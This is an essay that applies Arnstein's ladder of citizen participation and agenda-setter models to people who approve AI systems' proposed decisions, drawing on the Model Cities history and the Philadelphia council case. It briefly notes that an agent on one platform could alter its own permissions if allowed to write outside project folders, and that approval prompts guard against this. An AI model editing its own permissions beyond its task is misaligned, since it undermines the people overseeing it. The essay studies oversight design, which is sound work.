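# Tokenism and the ladder of citizen participation applied to human approval of AI decisions

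## What is Arnstein's ladder, and what does a human approver of AI decisions do?

The ladder of citizen participation ranks the ways public bodies involve people in decisions by how much power each gives those people over the result. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, published it in 1969 in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She called the middle three of its eight rungs "tokenism" because people on them are heard but have no means of making their views count. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the ladder, mostly to ask how much say the public has in the design of AI systems. It is also relevant when an AI system proposes a decision that a person must approve before it takes effect. The approver may have real power over the result or may only supply a signature. Arnstein built her ladder to distinguish these two conditions, though for people in a very different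 position from most of those who now approve AI decisions.

### Arnstein and the programmes she worked on

Arnstein (1930–1997) came to planning from social work. She was a caseworker in the juvenile courts of Alameda County, California, and later served on a federal committee on juvenile delinquency under President Kennedy, where she worked on the first fourteen experimental Community Action projects (American Planning Association, *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*). She then led the development of a federal strategy to desegregate American hospitals, according to the *Sherry Arnstein Biography* published by AACOM, the association of osteopathic medical colleges that she directed late in her career. In 1967 and 1968 she was chief adviser on citizen participation in the Model Cities Program at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Gaber (2019), in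 *Building "A Ladder of Citizen Participation"*, traces her ladder article to her experience there.

Arnstein drew her examples from three federal programmes: urban renewal, the anti-poverty programme and Model Cities. Urban renewal cleared and rebuilt city districts. Together with highway construction, it displaced hundreds of thousands of people, disproportionately poor and Black, according to Civil Beat's *A bold anti-poverty experiment from the 1960s could inspire housing justice* (2025). The anti-poverty programme worked through some 1,000 local Community Action Programs, under a provision that called for "maximum feasible participation" of the poor. Model Cities became law in November 1966. According to Schindler's *Model Conflicts*, its designers thought that selected poor and mostly minority neighbourhoods could be "turned around" within five years, with federal grants that officials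 and residents would decide together how to spend. But the law sent the money through city hall and gave the final say to the elected city council. Arnstein saw this as a deliberate retreat, writing that HUD's policymakers wanted the genie of citizen power back in its bottle.

For Arnstein, participation is another name for "citizen power". She meant that power must pass to "have-not" citizens, whom politics and the economy have so far left out, so that they help decide how officials share information, set goals, allocate tax money, run programmes and award contracts. In her article, the have-nots are poor Black, Mexican-American, Puerto Rican, Native American and white citizens, and those on the other side are the "powerholders". As an illustration, she used a 1968 French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate", beginning with "I participate" and ending with "they profit".

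Under this definition, participation is a share of power, so attendance at a meeting is not evidence of it, and a process that leaves everybody's power unchanged has failed, however much the participants enjoyed it. One could object that the definition excludes, by stipulation, any worth a hearing may have of its own. Arnstein openly described the typology as "designed to be provocative".

### The eight rungs

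The two lowest rungs make up what Arnstein called nonparticipation. On the first, manipulation, officials put people on advisory bodies to educate them or engineer their support. Her example is a neighbourhood council whose members sign a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service centre and discover after it opens that it only refers residents to the same old agencies across town. On the second, therapy, officials treat participants' powerlessness as an illness to cure. A father in Pennsylvania, whose baby had died after a hospital doctor sent it home, complained to the board of the local Community Action Agency. The board invited him to child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

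The next three rungs are tokenism. Informing, the third rung, is usually a one-way flow of facts from officials to citizens. In Providence, Rhode Island, residents' representatives noticed that a plan for six small playgrounds put four in the white part of the neighbourhood and two in the black part. A city official responded with a technical explanation of costs and available land that most of the residents could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. In consultation, the fourth rung, officials ask citizens for their views through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and hearings, with no assurance that anybody will act on them. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, an official asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, one item in a proposal they had not helped write, and told them that this was participation in planning. Placation, the fifth rung, gives people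 some influence. They may advise or plan, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. A typical method is to put a few hand-picked poor people on a board where the established members can outvote them. Arnstein placed the vast majority of Model Cities programmes on this rung or lower.

Arnstein thought the informing and consulting rungs could be legitimate steps towards fuller participation, but that they became token when officials offered nothing beyond them. She described a case in Denver where consultation worked. Planners had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

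The three rungs above placation are degrees of citizen power. In a partnership, citizens and powerholders negotiate and share decisions under ground rules that neither side can change alone. In Philadelphia, for example, the residents' organisation obtained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant say over a particular plan or programme. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven reached this rung. Their corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire its own staff and consultants, and it held eleven of the 21 seats on the board that would review the plan. On the top rung, citizen control, residents govern a programme or an institution and negotiate the conditions under which outsiders may change it. One of Arnstein's examples is the Hough Area Development Corporation in Cleveland, which leaders of community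 organisations ran with a federal grant of $1.8 million. No Model City reached this rung, because the city council had final approval.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. Neither the have-nots nor the powerholders are "homogeneous blocs", since each side contains factions and rival interests, but she defended the two-sided picture because each side mostly sees the other that way. Real cases might need 150 rungs, with less sharp distinctions between them. The same practice can also appear on several rungs. For example, a city may hire poor residents to co-opt them, to placate them or to use their skills. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, including racism and paternalism among powerholders and the difficulty have-nots face in organising a representative and accountable group.

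Gaber argues that Arnstein's article covers only half of her work on participation at HUD. The other half concerned local governments that took the lead in building long-term partnerships with community groups. According to the American Planning Association's summary, the HUD technical bulletin that Gaber identifies as the ladder's source also contained a "checklist for action" by a coalition of officials and neighbourhood representatives, who were to find common ground. Arnstein's view of participation therefore included cooperation as well as the struggle between two camps that readers remember.

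Work applying the ladder to AI has kept Arnstein's focus on the struggle for power. *The Right to AI* (2025) places the users of AI systems on the rungs of informing or consultation "at best", and finds that practice rarely reaches partnership or citizen control. Mushkani's doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, *The urban right to AI* (2026), includes a right to "participate as power" among residents' minimum entitlements. Both works are about the public's part in designing and governing AI systems, which is a different activity from approving single decisions.

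### The approval role and four rights inside it

In an approval role, a person decides whether to accept an AI system's proposed decision before it takes effect. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over several steps, using tools such as a command line) help scientists run computing workflows. Before an agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a workflow, the software can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's own project folders without a prompt. Writes elsewhere in the user's home directory need approval, because the agent could otherwise change its configuration and alter its own permissions. Every workflow submission also needs approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

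The agent composes the action, and the people who built and configured the platform decided which actions require the scientist's approval. Together they are the proposer, meaning whoever decides what comes before the approver. The scientist approves changes to her own files, on her own behalf. An official who approves a benefit decision drafted by a machine acts on behalf of an agency, and the person affected by the decision cannot approve or reject it.

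The word "approval" also covers four rights that a person can hold separately: to be told of a proposal, to refuse it (a veto), to amend it before accepting it, and to initiate, which means putting forward a proposal of one's own and having it decided on. Residents of Philadelphia acquired these rights more or less in that order. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for a Model Cities grant, then called a hasty meeting of community leaders and asked for their endorsement. At that point the residents knew of the plan but had no part in it. They refused, protesting and threatening to mobilise the neighbourhood against the application, and got a couple of weeks to review it. They then amended it with a substitute section on citizen participation, which replaced a weak advisory role with shared power, and the city included their section word for word. Under the resulting arrangement,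 their organisation could initiate its own plans as well as review and hold up those of city agencies.

Someone who is only an approver has the first two of these rights and lacks the other two, but many approvers do more than approve. The scientist gave the agent its task and can give it another, so she also has a right to initiate, which the prompt on her screen does not show. A clerk who works through a queue of machine-made proposals may have no such right, even though the clerk's prompt could be identical.

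*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) makes similar distinctions, adapting Arnstein's ladder into three ideals for participation in AI: informedness, consent and agency. Informedness corresponds to the right to be told, and consent roughly to the right to refuse. Agency presumably includes both amending and initiating. For approval, these two are better kept separate, because a person who edits a draft still starts from somebody else's idea of what needs a decision.

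### Scales that rank machines

Engineers had ladders for how people and machines share control long before there were AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced the classic one, which has ten levels. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a condensed version. At level 1, the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer suggests a full set of options, then a few, then only one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9, it acts without asking and informs the human afterwards, with less obligation to do so at each level. At level 10, it ignores the human altogether. An approver is at level 5. The step to level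 6 is larger than it looks, because the computer no longer needs a response from the human before it acts.

According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank created the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it to guide design. Johnson and colleagues point out that the table's original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that researchers later extended it to whole systems of people and machines.

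*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for whole tasks. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far the agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats this as the developers' choice, so a highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. Each of the five levels is a different role for the user, and the paper illustrates them all with the same example, in which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

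| Role of the user | What the user does in the example | Rights over the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and leads the work; the agent assists | Initiates throughout |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan and can take over its tasks | Amends directly |
| 3. Consultant | Sends comments, from which the agent redrafts the plan | Requests amendments |
| 4. Approver | Sees the plan without commenting on it; supplies credentials; confirms or rejects the format of the report | Is told, and can refuse at certain points |
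| 5. Observer | Reads activity logs | Is told, and can only switch everything off |

The user has fewer of the four rights further down the table, whose last column applies them to the example. By the fourth level, one step above observation, she can no longer amend the agent's proposals. If she rejects the proposed format, the agent draws up a list of alternatives for her to choose from. She can also specify, before the work begins, which actions will require her approval, a power that is not evident from the title "approver". That setting could matter more than any single yes or no later. Feng and colleagues leave open how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", which means approving without judging the content for themselves.

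The five roles are already used in practice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort organisations' agents by risk and applies stricter governance to the higher levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, take the second level as the minimum for inclusion and document each product's approval requirements. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which depends on the system's design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. Two people can therefore hold the same role on the scale while one approves drafts and the other approves payments that cannot be reversed.

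The scales of autonomy rank arrangements by who performs the task and how far a human takes part in it, while Arnstein's ladder ranks them by who determines the outcome, so it would be a mistake to match the fourth role to a particular rung. Involvement and control can differ widely. Residents in the Model Cities programmes attended as many as three to five meetings a week, but in most cities they determined very little. Conversely, Johnson and colleagues observe that a machine may perform every part of a job and still have no freedom from outside control, if a human directs all that it does. They also point out that the level numbers cannot settle who holds the power when one party fetches the options and can filter them, and the other has no independent way of knowing what the options are.

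The same yes-or-no prompt can appear at the first and fourth levels of Feng and colleagues' scale. At the first level, an operator who planned the work herself approves actions the agent suggests before it executes them. At the fourth, an approver answers the same prompt about a step in a plan she had no part in making. Her approval may also change very little. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it on its own. Arnstein distinguished "the empty ritual of participation" from "the real power needed to affect the outcome". A record of the click would look the same in either case, so what makes an approval a decision rather than a ritual?

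## Where does a right to approve or refuse sit on the ladder?

Arnstein's ladder has no separate rung for approval. Citizens sign, endorse, vote on or veto other people's proposals at almost every level, and on some rungs officials do the same with citizens' proposals. The act is much the same in each example, but the examples differ in how much the approver knew, what would have happened after a refusal, and who could change the arrangement.

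### Signatures, shows of hands and vetoes

Arnstein put the "rubberstamp" committees of the urban renewal programme on the bottom rung. City officials appointed citizens to these committees but did the advising themselves, so the committees mostly lent their names to the city's plans. The neighbourhood council that signed for the $2 million service centre is on the same rung. Its members approved it willingly and proudly, and the agency had their signatures to prove that "grassroots people" had taken part. But officials had described the centre only in general terms, nobody had asked whether the neighbourhood needed a place that made referrals, and the members had no adviser of their own to explain the legal fine print. They ended up worse off, because the old agencies across town would no longer see anyone without a slip from the new centre.

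The Providence residents in the third-rung example also approved something they could not assess when they endorsed the unequal plan for playgrounds. Federal observers at the meeting could see that the available money would have paid for a fairer distribution, but the city official did not present one.

The New Haven show of hands, on the fourth rung, looked like a vote. Members of the Hill Parents Association had asked why residents had no part in drawing up the proposal. The director of the local anti-poverty agency answered that it was only a request for planning money and that residents would be involved later. He then asked for a show of hands on each component, from a stage with no neighbourhood representatives on it. An observer compared the question about the health clinic to asking who favours motherhood. Such a vote cannot show whether people would have preferred something else.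 Arnstein made a similar point about surveys. Poor mothers repeatedly told interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else was possible. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was an option.

On the fifth rung, citizens propose and officials, rather than citizens, do the approving. The officials judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible, and they have the power. The role of approver is therefore not weak in itself. Officials who reject a residents' plan have staff who can write another one, and they can usually wait. The people who signed for the service centre had neither advantage.

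Arnstein described citizen vetoes on the next two rungs, partnership and delegated power. She said the Philadelphia residents' organisation, her example of partnership, had one. Under delegated power, she described cities where citizens and officials plan in separate, parallel groups, and the citizens can veto what negotiation fails to resolve. She thought this suited groups too bitter from past dealings with city hall to plan jointly. In Richmond, California, the city council had agreed to a citizens' "counter-veto", but its terms were ambiguous and still untested.

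No Model City reached the eighth rung, because the elected city council held final approval. Even where residents had a majority on the planning board, HUD could not fund their plan without the council's approval. The sociologist Daniel Patrick Moynihan had objected that a city council already represents the community. Arnstein replied by quoting Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years and needed a lawsuit to get its first congressman. A council's approval on behalf of the public may be legitimate, but it does not mean that the people who will live with the decision have approved it.

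### Boards that approved "in a formalistic way"

The closest historical match to approving an AI system's output is in a report that Arnstein quoted at length. OSTI, a private firm with a federal anti-poverty agency contract to give residents in the north-eastern Model Cities technical assistance and training, circulated the report in February 1969. In most cities, it found, staff planners did the planning, and citizens had a peripheral role as "watchdog and, ultimately, the 'rubber stamp'" of the resulting plan. Policy boards approved the staff's major planning decisions "in a formalistic way".

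The match is close because both cases divide the labour in the same way. One party, with time and expertise that the other lacks, prepares a complete proposal and hands it over for approval. The board's approval can become a formality even if no one deceives or threatens it. An official reviewing a machine-drafted decision on a benefit claim, or a scientist reviewing a command proposed by an AI agent, also receives a finished proposal.

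The match is not exact. The policy boards seated officials and other local leaders alongside any residents the cities included, so a board's formal approval was not always approval by citizens. The planners also had their own interests. A 1968 HUD staff study, which Arnstein summarised, listed the vested interests of established city agencies as a major hidden agenda. A scientist who approves an agent's work on her own files faces no such competing interests. The comparison fits better when the organisation that configured the AI system wants something that the approver or the people affected by the decision do not.

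A right to initiate plans can be as empty as a right to approve them. In some cities the residents were responsible for writing the plans themselves, but OSTI found that they had too little time and too little independent technical help to produce anything but "very traditional approaches". The HUD study also found that residents lacked the information to review the agencies' plans or to start their own, and that they did not know they had the right to refuse technical help from city staff whom they distrusted.

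### The Area Wide Council in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's residents had more leverage than the others. The city had rushed its application to meet a federal deadline without consulting any of the quarter of a million people in the target area, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*. It then needed endorsements quickly, so a refusal could do it real damage.

*Citizen Participation in the Model Cities Program* (Kline and Le Gates, 1971) describes how the residents used this position. Neighbourhood representatives on two of the city's subcommittees could not rework all 400 pages in the time their refusal had won, so they concentrated on the section about citizen participation and on passages they found paternalistic. Representatives of more than 140 black, Puerto Rican and white groups helped work out the details. This was a shrewd use of a short review, because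 the residents let most of the city's text stand but changed the rules everyone would follow in later decisions.

The city applied on 3 March 1967, according to the chronology in *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. George W. Romney* (Adams, 1970), an opinion in a later lawsuit over the programme. On 29 April, about 500 neighbourhood representatives voted to form the Area Wide Council. It set up sixteen local "hubs", each with a full-time field worker, and the hubs sent delegates to an executive board. HUD awarded a planning grant that November. Two months later, Kline and Le Gates report, the council signed a contract with the city for $18,000 a month, which the city raised to $46,000 after roughly seven months. Arnstein put the sum at more than $20,000 and recorded that the council used it to maintain the neighbourhood organisation, pay citizen leaders $7 a meeting, and employ its own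 organisers, planners and other technicians.

The contract let the council initiate and review plans, plan jointly with the city's Model Cities agency, and attend the agency's meetings. It is less clear whether the council could stop a plan. Arnstein called the council's power a veto, because the agency could submit nothing to the city council until it had settled any differences with the residents' organisation. Kline and Le Gates add that the two sides had to negotiate towards a solution both could accept, but that the mayor made the final decision if mediation failed.

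Their version is probably more reliable. Both were lawyers, and Kline, who had worked on the council's appeal brief, had no reason to understate the council's powers. The council also did not claim a veto in court. If the mayor had the last word, the residents could delay a plan and force a negotiation, but their refusal would not be final. On a strict reading of Arnstein's definitions, that would be placation, in which powerholders keep the right to decide.

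Yet for about a year the arrangement worked much like the partnership Arnstein described. Kline and Le Gates found disputes during the planning period but no serious breakdown. The council's leaders recalled trading priorities with the city so that each side got some of what it wanted, and the mayor praised the partnership. In the plan they submitted on 30 April 1969, the two sides named poverty and powerlessness as the area's basic problems and proposed, among other things, a land bank, a housing corporation and an institute to retrain teachers. Seven new non-profit corporations would run much of the programme. The council would choose most of the directors of four of them and a large minority of the directors of the other three.

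On 27 May, Floyd Hyde, the HUD assistant secretary in charge of Model Cities, objected in a letter to the mayor that the plan relied too heavily on new corporations and on the council, and involved the city too little. HUD had a reason to object besides any wish to weaken the residents, because its officials had been warning since February of a conflict of interest if the organisation that planned and evaluated the programme also operated it. Biggs (1972), in *North City Area-wide Council, Inc. v. George W. Romney*, a later opinion in the same lawsuit, accepted that such a conflict was "undoubtedly present". According to a HUD memorandum from April, the council's executive director, William Meek, had agreed that the council would not present a plan that involved it in extensive operations.

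What followed is harder to defend. On 2 June, a HUD official met Goldie Watson, who ran Model Cities for the city, and gave her ten days to submit an acceptable plan. She protested against the new policy but eventually gave in. Biggs remarked in a footnote that "who pays the piper calls the tune". At a meeting the next day, the council's president was willing to help with the reply, but Meek was not. On 6 June, Meek telegraphed the mayor and Watson to ask for a postponement until they had met the council's board. Watson's reply, sent on 9 June, limited the council to a third of the directors of any corporation and noted that she had prepared it without the council's "participation, review or endorsement". HUD accepted the change on 3 July but added the conditions that, after the first year, the council could choose no directors and none of its members could serve as one.

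The council's contract had expired on 30 June. The city offered a new one under the changed terms, worth $540,000 for the year, and the council refused it. The city then accepted more than $3 million from HUD and organised a different citizens' committee of 47 members, at least fifteen of whom had belonged to the old council.

The residents refused the city twice. In 1967 they refused to endorse an application and gained a share in the planning. In 1969 they refused a contract and lost their place altogether, even though they were better organised and better funded by then. But the fallback, meaning what happens if the approver refuses, had changed. Refusal put the city's grant at risk in 1967, whereas by 1969 the city could take the money and find other citizens.

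Arnstein's article appeared in July 1969, the same month HUD approved the new terms. She had written that a partnership gives citizens influence "as long as both parties find it useful to maintain" it, and she reported that the citizens' council was confident it could deal with late objections from the city council. But the decisive objection came from HUD, which had authority over both partners.

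### What the courts gave back

In August 1969, the Area Wide Council sued HUD and the city, arguing that they had breached the Model Cities Act, which required "widespread citizen participation". The district court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, chiefly that the council lacked standing. It added that the council would have lost anyway, since adding another citizens' group would only make participation more widespread. Kline and Le Gates answered that the council objected to the city and HUD acting on their own, and that the additional groups diluted its influence.

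The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in July 1970. Writing for the court, Adams defined the issue as "not citizen veto or even approval, but citizen participation, negotiation, and consultation" in major decisions. The law required this for a change in the programme's basic strategy, though not for every decision. HUD had therefore broken the law twice, by accepting the city's revision and by adding its own terms, both without citizen participation. Officials had to consult the council even though they already knew its views.

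This was a real victory, though for a lesser right than the one Arnstein had described. Residents could insist that officials consult and negotiate with them, but the court did not say what would happen if they still objected. Kline and Le Gates thought it highly unlikely that any court would give citizens a veto. They proposed borrowing a test from American labour law, which requires employers to bargain with unions in good faith. Judges applying that test look for signs that the bargaining is a sham, such as unexplained delay or negotiators with no authority "to do more than argue or listen". Employers may also break the law by acting alone on a matter under negotiation, even to the workers' advantage. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer who had raised wages above anything he had offered the union in negotiations. This approach is attractive because it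 examines the proposer's conduct, and a signature from the other side proves little about whether any bargaining took place.

The victory also had little immediate effect. The council's lawyers had agreed that the court need not decide whether everything done since June 1969 was illegal, so the programme continued with the replacement committee. After a trial, Davis (1971), in *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney*, dismissed the complaint again, and in 1972 the appeals court reversed him a second time. Biggs directed that the council be reinstated, that the city negotiate a new contract with it in good faith, and that HUD and the city negotiate over every change since 27 May 1969. By then the council had been out of the programme for more than two years, and an order to negotiate could not restore the position it had held when the city needed its agreement. When the case came back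 again, the Court of Appeals observed that "the end appears nowhere in sight".

Meanwhile, HUD had made the new policy general. Kline and Le Gates trace it through a series of directives under the Nixon administration. One, from December 1969, gave mayors and local governing bodies "ultimate responsibility" for the programme. Another barred citizens' groups from choosing more than a third of the board of any community development corporation that Model Cities money supported. A third, from November 1970, largely prohibited new neighbourhood-controlled bodies where an existing agency could do the work. These directives reduced what residents could decide or run for themselves, but they left the meetings in place and did not forbid residents to review or endorse a plan.

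### Arnstein's conditions for real power

Arnstein thought partnership worked best when citizen leaders were accountable to an organised base in the community, and when their group had enough money to pay them for their time and to hire and fire its own technicians, lawyers and organisers. Her conditions also barred either side from changing the agreed ground rules alone, but they did not include a voting rule.

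An organised base makes a refusal matter. Philadelphia's officials could not easily ignore a federation of well over a hundred groups in 1967, and the council's leaders later said that when the city splintered them, "we lost the only real power we had". An organised base also makes the approver answerable to somebody. Without one, a representative may have a vote but approve plans only on her own behalf. According to the HUD staff study, the residents who took part in many cities came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, and their acceptance of a plan was unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed, the young or the very poor.

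Money buys time, which was scarce for people who attended up to five unpaid meetings a week. But Philadelphia suggests that Arnstein's condition needs strengthening to address who can cut the money off. The council was funded through a contract with the city whose plans it reviewed, and the city could let that contract lapse. Arnstein came close to this point in her account of citizen control, where she noted that the model most people advocated was a neighbourhood corporation with no intermediary between it and the source of funds.

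The Providence case shows why the power to fire technicians matters. The only person who could explain the playground plan worked for the city that had proposed it. Someone who asks an AI system to justify its own proposal, and has no other way to check the answer, is in a similar position. A colleague or separate tool that the approver chose herself, and could replace, would come closer to what Arnstein had in mind.

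HUD's standards from October 1967 had covered much of this. They called for leaders whom residents accepted, information early enough for residents to react to proposals and initiate others, professional assistance provided in a way residents agreed to, and financial help. But they did not specify what residents had the authority to decide. As a result, Kline and Le Gates write, the power of citizens' groups depended on how willing and able they were to play politics in each city.

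The last condition, about ground rules, failed in Philadelphia because of a third party, which a ladder with only two sides does not anticipate. The city and the council had agreed on rules with each other, but HUD was not bound by their agreement and could impose new rules on both. Approvers of AI decisions often face more than one party that can change the rules. PegasusAI Studio, a platform for scientific workflows, asks for the user's approval before an agent writes to files that could alter its own permissions. This stops the agent from changing the rules alone, but it does not stop the people who run the platform from changing them.

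### Is a binding veto always at least a partnership?

A right to approve therefore seems to have no fixed rung, but one could object that most of the approvals on Arnstein's lower rungs were not vetoes. Nothing in her account suggests that a show of hands against the clinic would have bound anyone in New Haven, and an outvoted minority on a board cannot refuse on the board's behalf. If a refusal does stop the proposal, the powerholders lose the sole right to decide that defines placation. The people who hold the veto can make their views count, because the powerholders must reach an agreement with them or give up the proposal. On this view, a binding veto belongs by definition at partnership or above, and the approvals on lower rungs only imitate one.

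The objection is partly right. None of Arnstein's low-rung cases clearly includes a refusal that would have bound the city, so those cases alone cannot show that a binding veto can be token. A veto also forces bargaining when its holder is ready to use it and the proposer badly needs an answer.

But the service centre example still counts against this view. Suppose the law had required the neighbourhood council's signature before the centre could go ahead. The members would have held a binding veto, but they could still have heard the same vague description, asked no more questions and signed with the same pride. Arnstein put the case on the bottom rung because officials engineered the members' support, and requiring that support would only have given the officials a stronger reason to engineer it. She asked whether people had the power needed to affect the outcome, and a right to refuse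 does not give them that power if they have no means of telling when to use it. One could say instead that the members would have had power and failed to use it, but Arnstein does not use the word "power" that way.

People can also have power without a formal veto. Buchanan's *Urban Renewal in DeSoto-Carr* describes a residents' committee in a poor black neighbourhood of St. Louis, which federal officials had told was advisory only. By late 1968, the committee and the city's redevelopment authority had nearly agreed on a plan for the land. On the afternoon of the meeting to approve it, the city's planning director insisted on adding an expressway that the committee had never discussed. The committee voted the plan down. The mayor's office needed the committee's approval within weeks for a federal funding application, so it ordered the expressway removed. The residents then got the commercial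 and industrial zones moved so that a corridor of housing could run through the area.

Buchanan could not decide whether the residents had won a veto or the authority had conceded only what it could spare to get work started. He reports that the residents did not know the authority had tried to settle the matter by assuring the planners that it would sell no land along the expressway's route during the first year. The refusal had removed the road from the plan, but the city could propose it again. Weissman (1978) reviewed research on such groups in *The Limits of Citizen Participation* and found that independent neighbourhood organisations had had limited influence on citywide anti-poverty programmes, and that scholars had seldom established what these organisations achieved. St. Louis and Philadelphia are therefore better evidence of how a refusal can work than of how often refusals worked.

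So the objection holds for a veto whose holder understands the proposal, can bear the consequences of refusing it and cannot easily be replaced. Others have to bargain with such a person, whatever her title. If any of these conditions fails, the right belongs on a lower rung of the ladder, even though it still exists formally. In the service centre's case, it belongs on the bottom rung.

Even a veto that meets all of them can only keep things as they are, and Arnstein's have-nots wanted change. A neighbourhood that rejects a bad plan still has its old housing and its old schools. Meek testified that he would rather have no Model Cities programme in Philadelphia than accept the new policy. The district judge took this as a sign that the council cared more for itself than for the community, but the appeals court found no support for that view in the record. Either way, losing the programme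 would have hurt an organisation whose members needed what it could bring. Approvers of AI decisions can meet the same limit. An official who rejects a machine's draft denying someone a benefit has not granted the benefit, and if the agency only runs the claim through the same system again, the applicant may be no better off.

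## How much power does a person have who can only say yes or no?

A person who rejects a proposal gets the fallback instead, so a veto is worth more to someone who can tolerate the fallback. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) formalizes this in a model of local referendums, where a school board or highway department proposes a budget that voters can only pass or reject.

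When only one body may make proposals and voters can only approve or reject them, voters who hold out for something better may never be offered it. Economists had usually assumed that majority voting produces whatever the median voter wants (the voter with as many people on one side of her as on the other), because a candidate who offers anything else should lose to a rival who offers that. A sole proposer, which Romer and Rosenthal called the "agenda setter", has no rival.

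### A final offer on a line from 0 to 100

The model also works with a single approver, and the arithmetic is easier. Suppose a decision can be any number from 0 to 100, such as the size of a budget. The approver wants 50 and dislikes a miss equally in either direction. The proposer wants 100 and makes one offer, which the approver can accept or refuse but not change. If she refuses, the result is 20.

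If the approver refuses, she gets 20, which is 30 points from what she wants. An outcome of 80 is equally far from it, so she accepts anything from 20 to 80, and the proposer offers 80. (At exactly 80 she is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, and an offer of 79 would give her a reason to.) She knows exactly what she is accepting and nobody has hurried her, but she ends up no better off than if she had refused.

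With other fallbacks, the same reasoning gives different offers:

| Fallback | Proposals the approver accepts | Proposer's offer | Distance of the result from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 |

In general, if the approver wants *a* and the fallback *f* is lower, she accepts everything up to 2*a* − *f*. The proposer offers that amount, or its own favourite if that is lower. Without a veto, the result would be 100 in every row. The veto has less effect when the fallback is worse for the approver. It lowers the result by 45 points when the fallback is 45, by 20 points when it is 20, and not at all when it is 0.

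The approver can lose even when the proposer means well. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that more spending on schools is good for the community. The loss depends on how far apart the two parties' preferences are. A proposer who wanted only 70 would offer 70 against a fallback of 20, and the approver would be 10 points better off than by refusing.

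If the approver has a right to amend, she changes any offer to 50, so the result is 50 in all three rows. This right gains her only 5 points when the fallback is 45, but 50 points when the fallback is 0, which is where the veto helps her least.

An approver can use a right to amend only if there is a proposal to amend. If the fallback is 60, the approver would accept anything from 40 to 60, but the proposer prefers none of these to 60. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer keeps the status quo in such cases. If the approver could amend, the proposer would have even more reason to propose nothing, because she could amend any proposal to 50. To get 50, she would need a right to initiate, and even that would fail if the proposer could veto her proposal.

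### Bridges and school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the model with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must first demolish the old one. Voters will approve a very expensive new bridge rather than go without if the old one is nearly useless, but the department has to propose something cheaper if the old one is sound. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge that is worth building does not depend on the old one's condition. In their example with three voters, when the old bridge is bad enough, the department gets a larger budget than any of the three would have chosen.

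The model also implies that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". On the line from 0 to 100, suppose an agency can spend 45 on its own authority and needs approval only for more. Refusal then means 45, and the agency gets 55. If the agency needs approval for all its spending, refusal means 0, and the agency gets 100. The approver has a say over more of the budget in the second arrangement but less influence on its size. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted the "zero-base" reviews then before Congress, which would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. An agency might gain from the threat of a zero budget if legislators were unwilling to lose its programme.

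Romer and Rosenthal's theory could be tested in Oregon, where school districts could spend up to a legal limit without a vote. The limit grew by 6 per cent a year from a base that depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and many districts had a base of zero or close to it. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low base would have higher budgets, because their voters faced closed schools if they refused. The state later changed the rule so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its proposal could still spend at least as much as the year before. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Two of the three researchers were testing their own theory, and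 school budgets are an unusually simple case, because voters decide on one number and the law sets the fallback. But a change in the rule is better evidence than a comparison between districts that may differ in many other ways.

The fallback can also get worse when an organisation introduces an AI system. Suppose an agency has staff who draft decisions on benefit claims, and it adds a system to draft them instead. At first, an official who refuses the system's draft can hand the claim to a colleague. If the agency then dismisses the drafting staff, she has to write the decision herself or let the claim wait. She has the same right to refuse as before, but she will probably accept worse drafts. The claimant's fallback is different, since a refused draft may mean another month without money.

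### Equal scores for unequal positions

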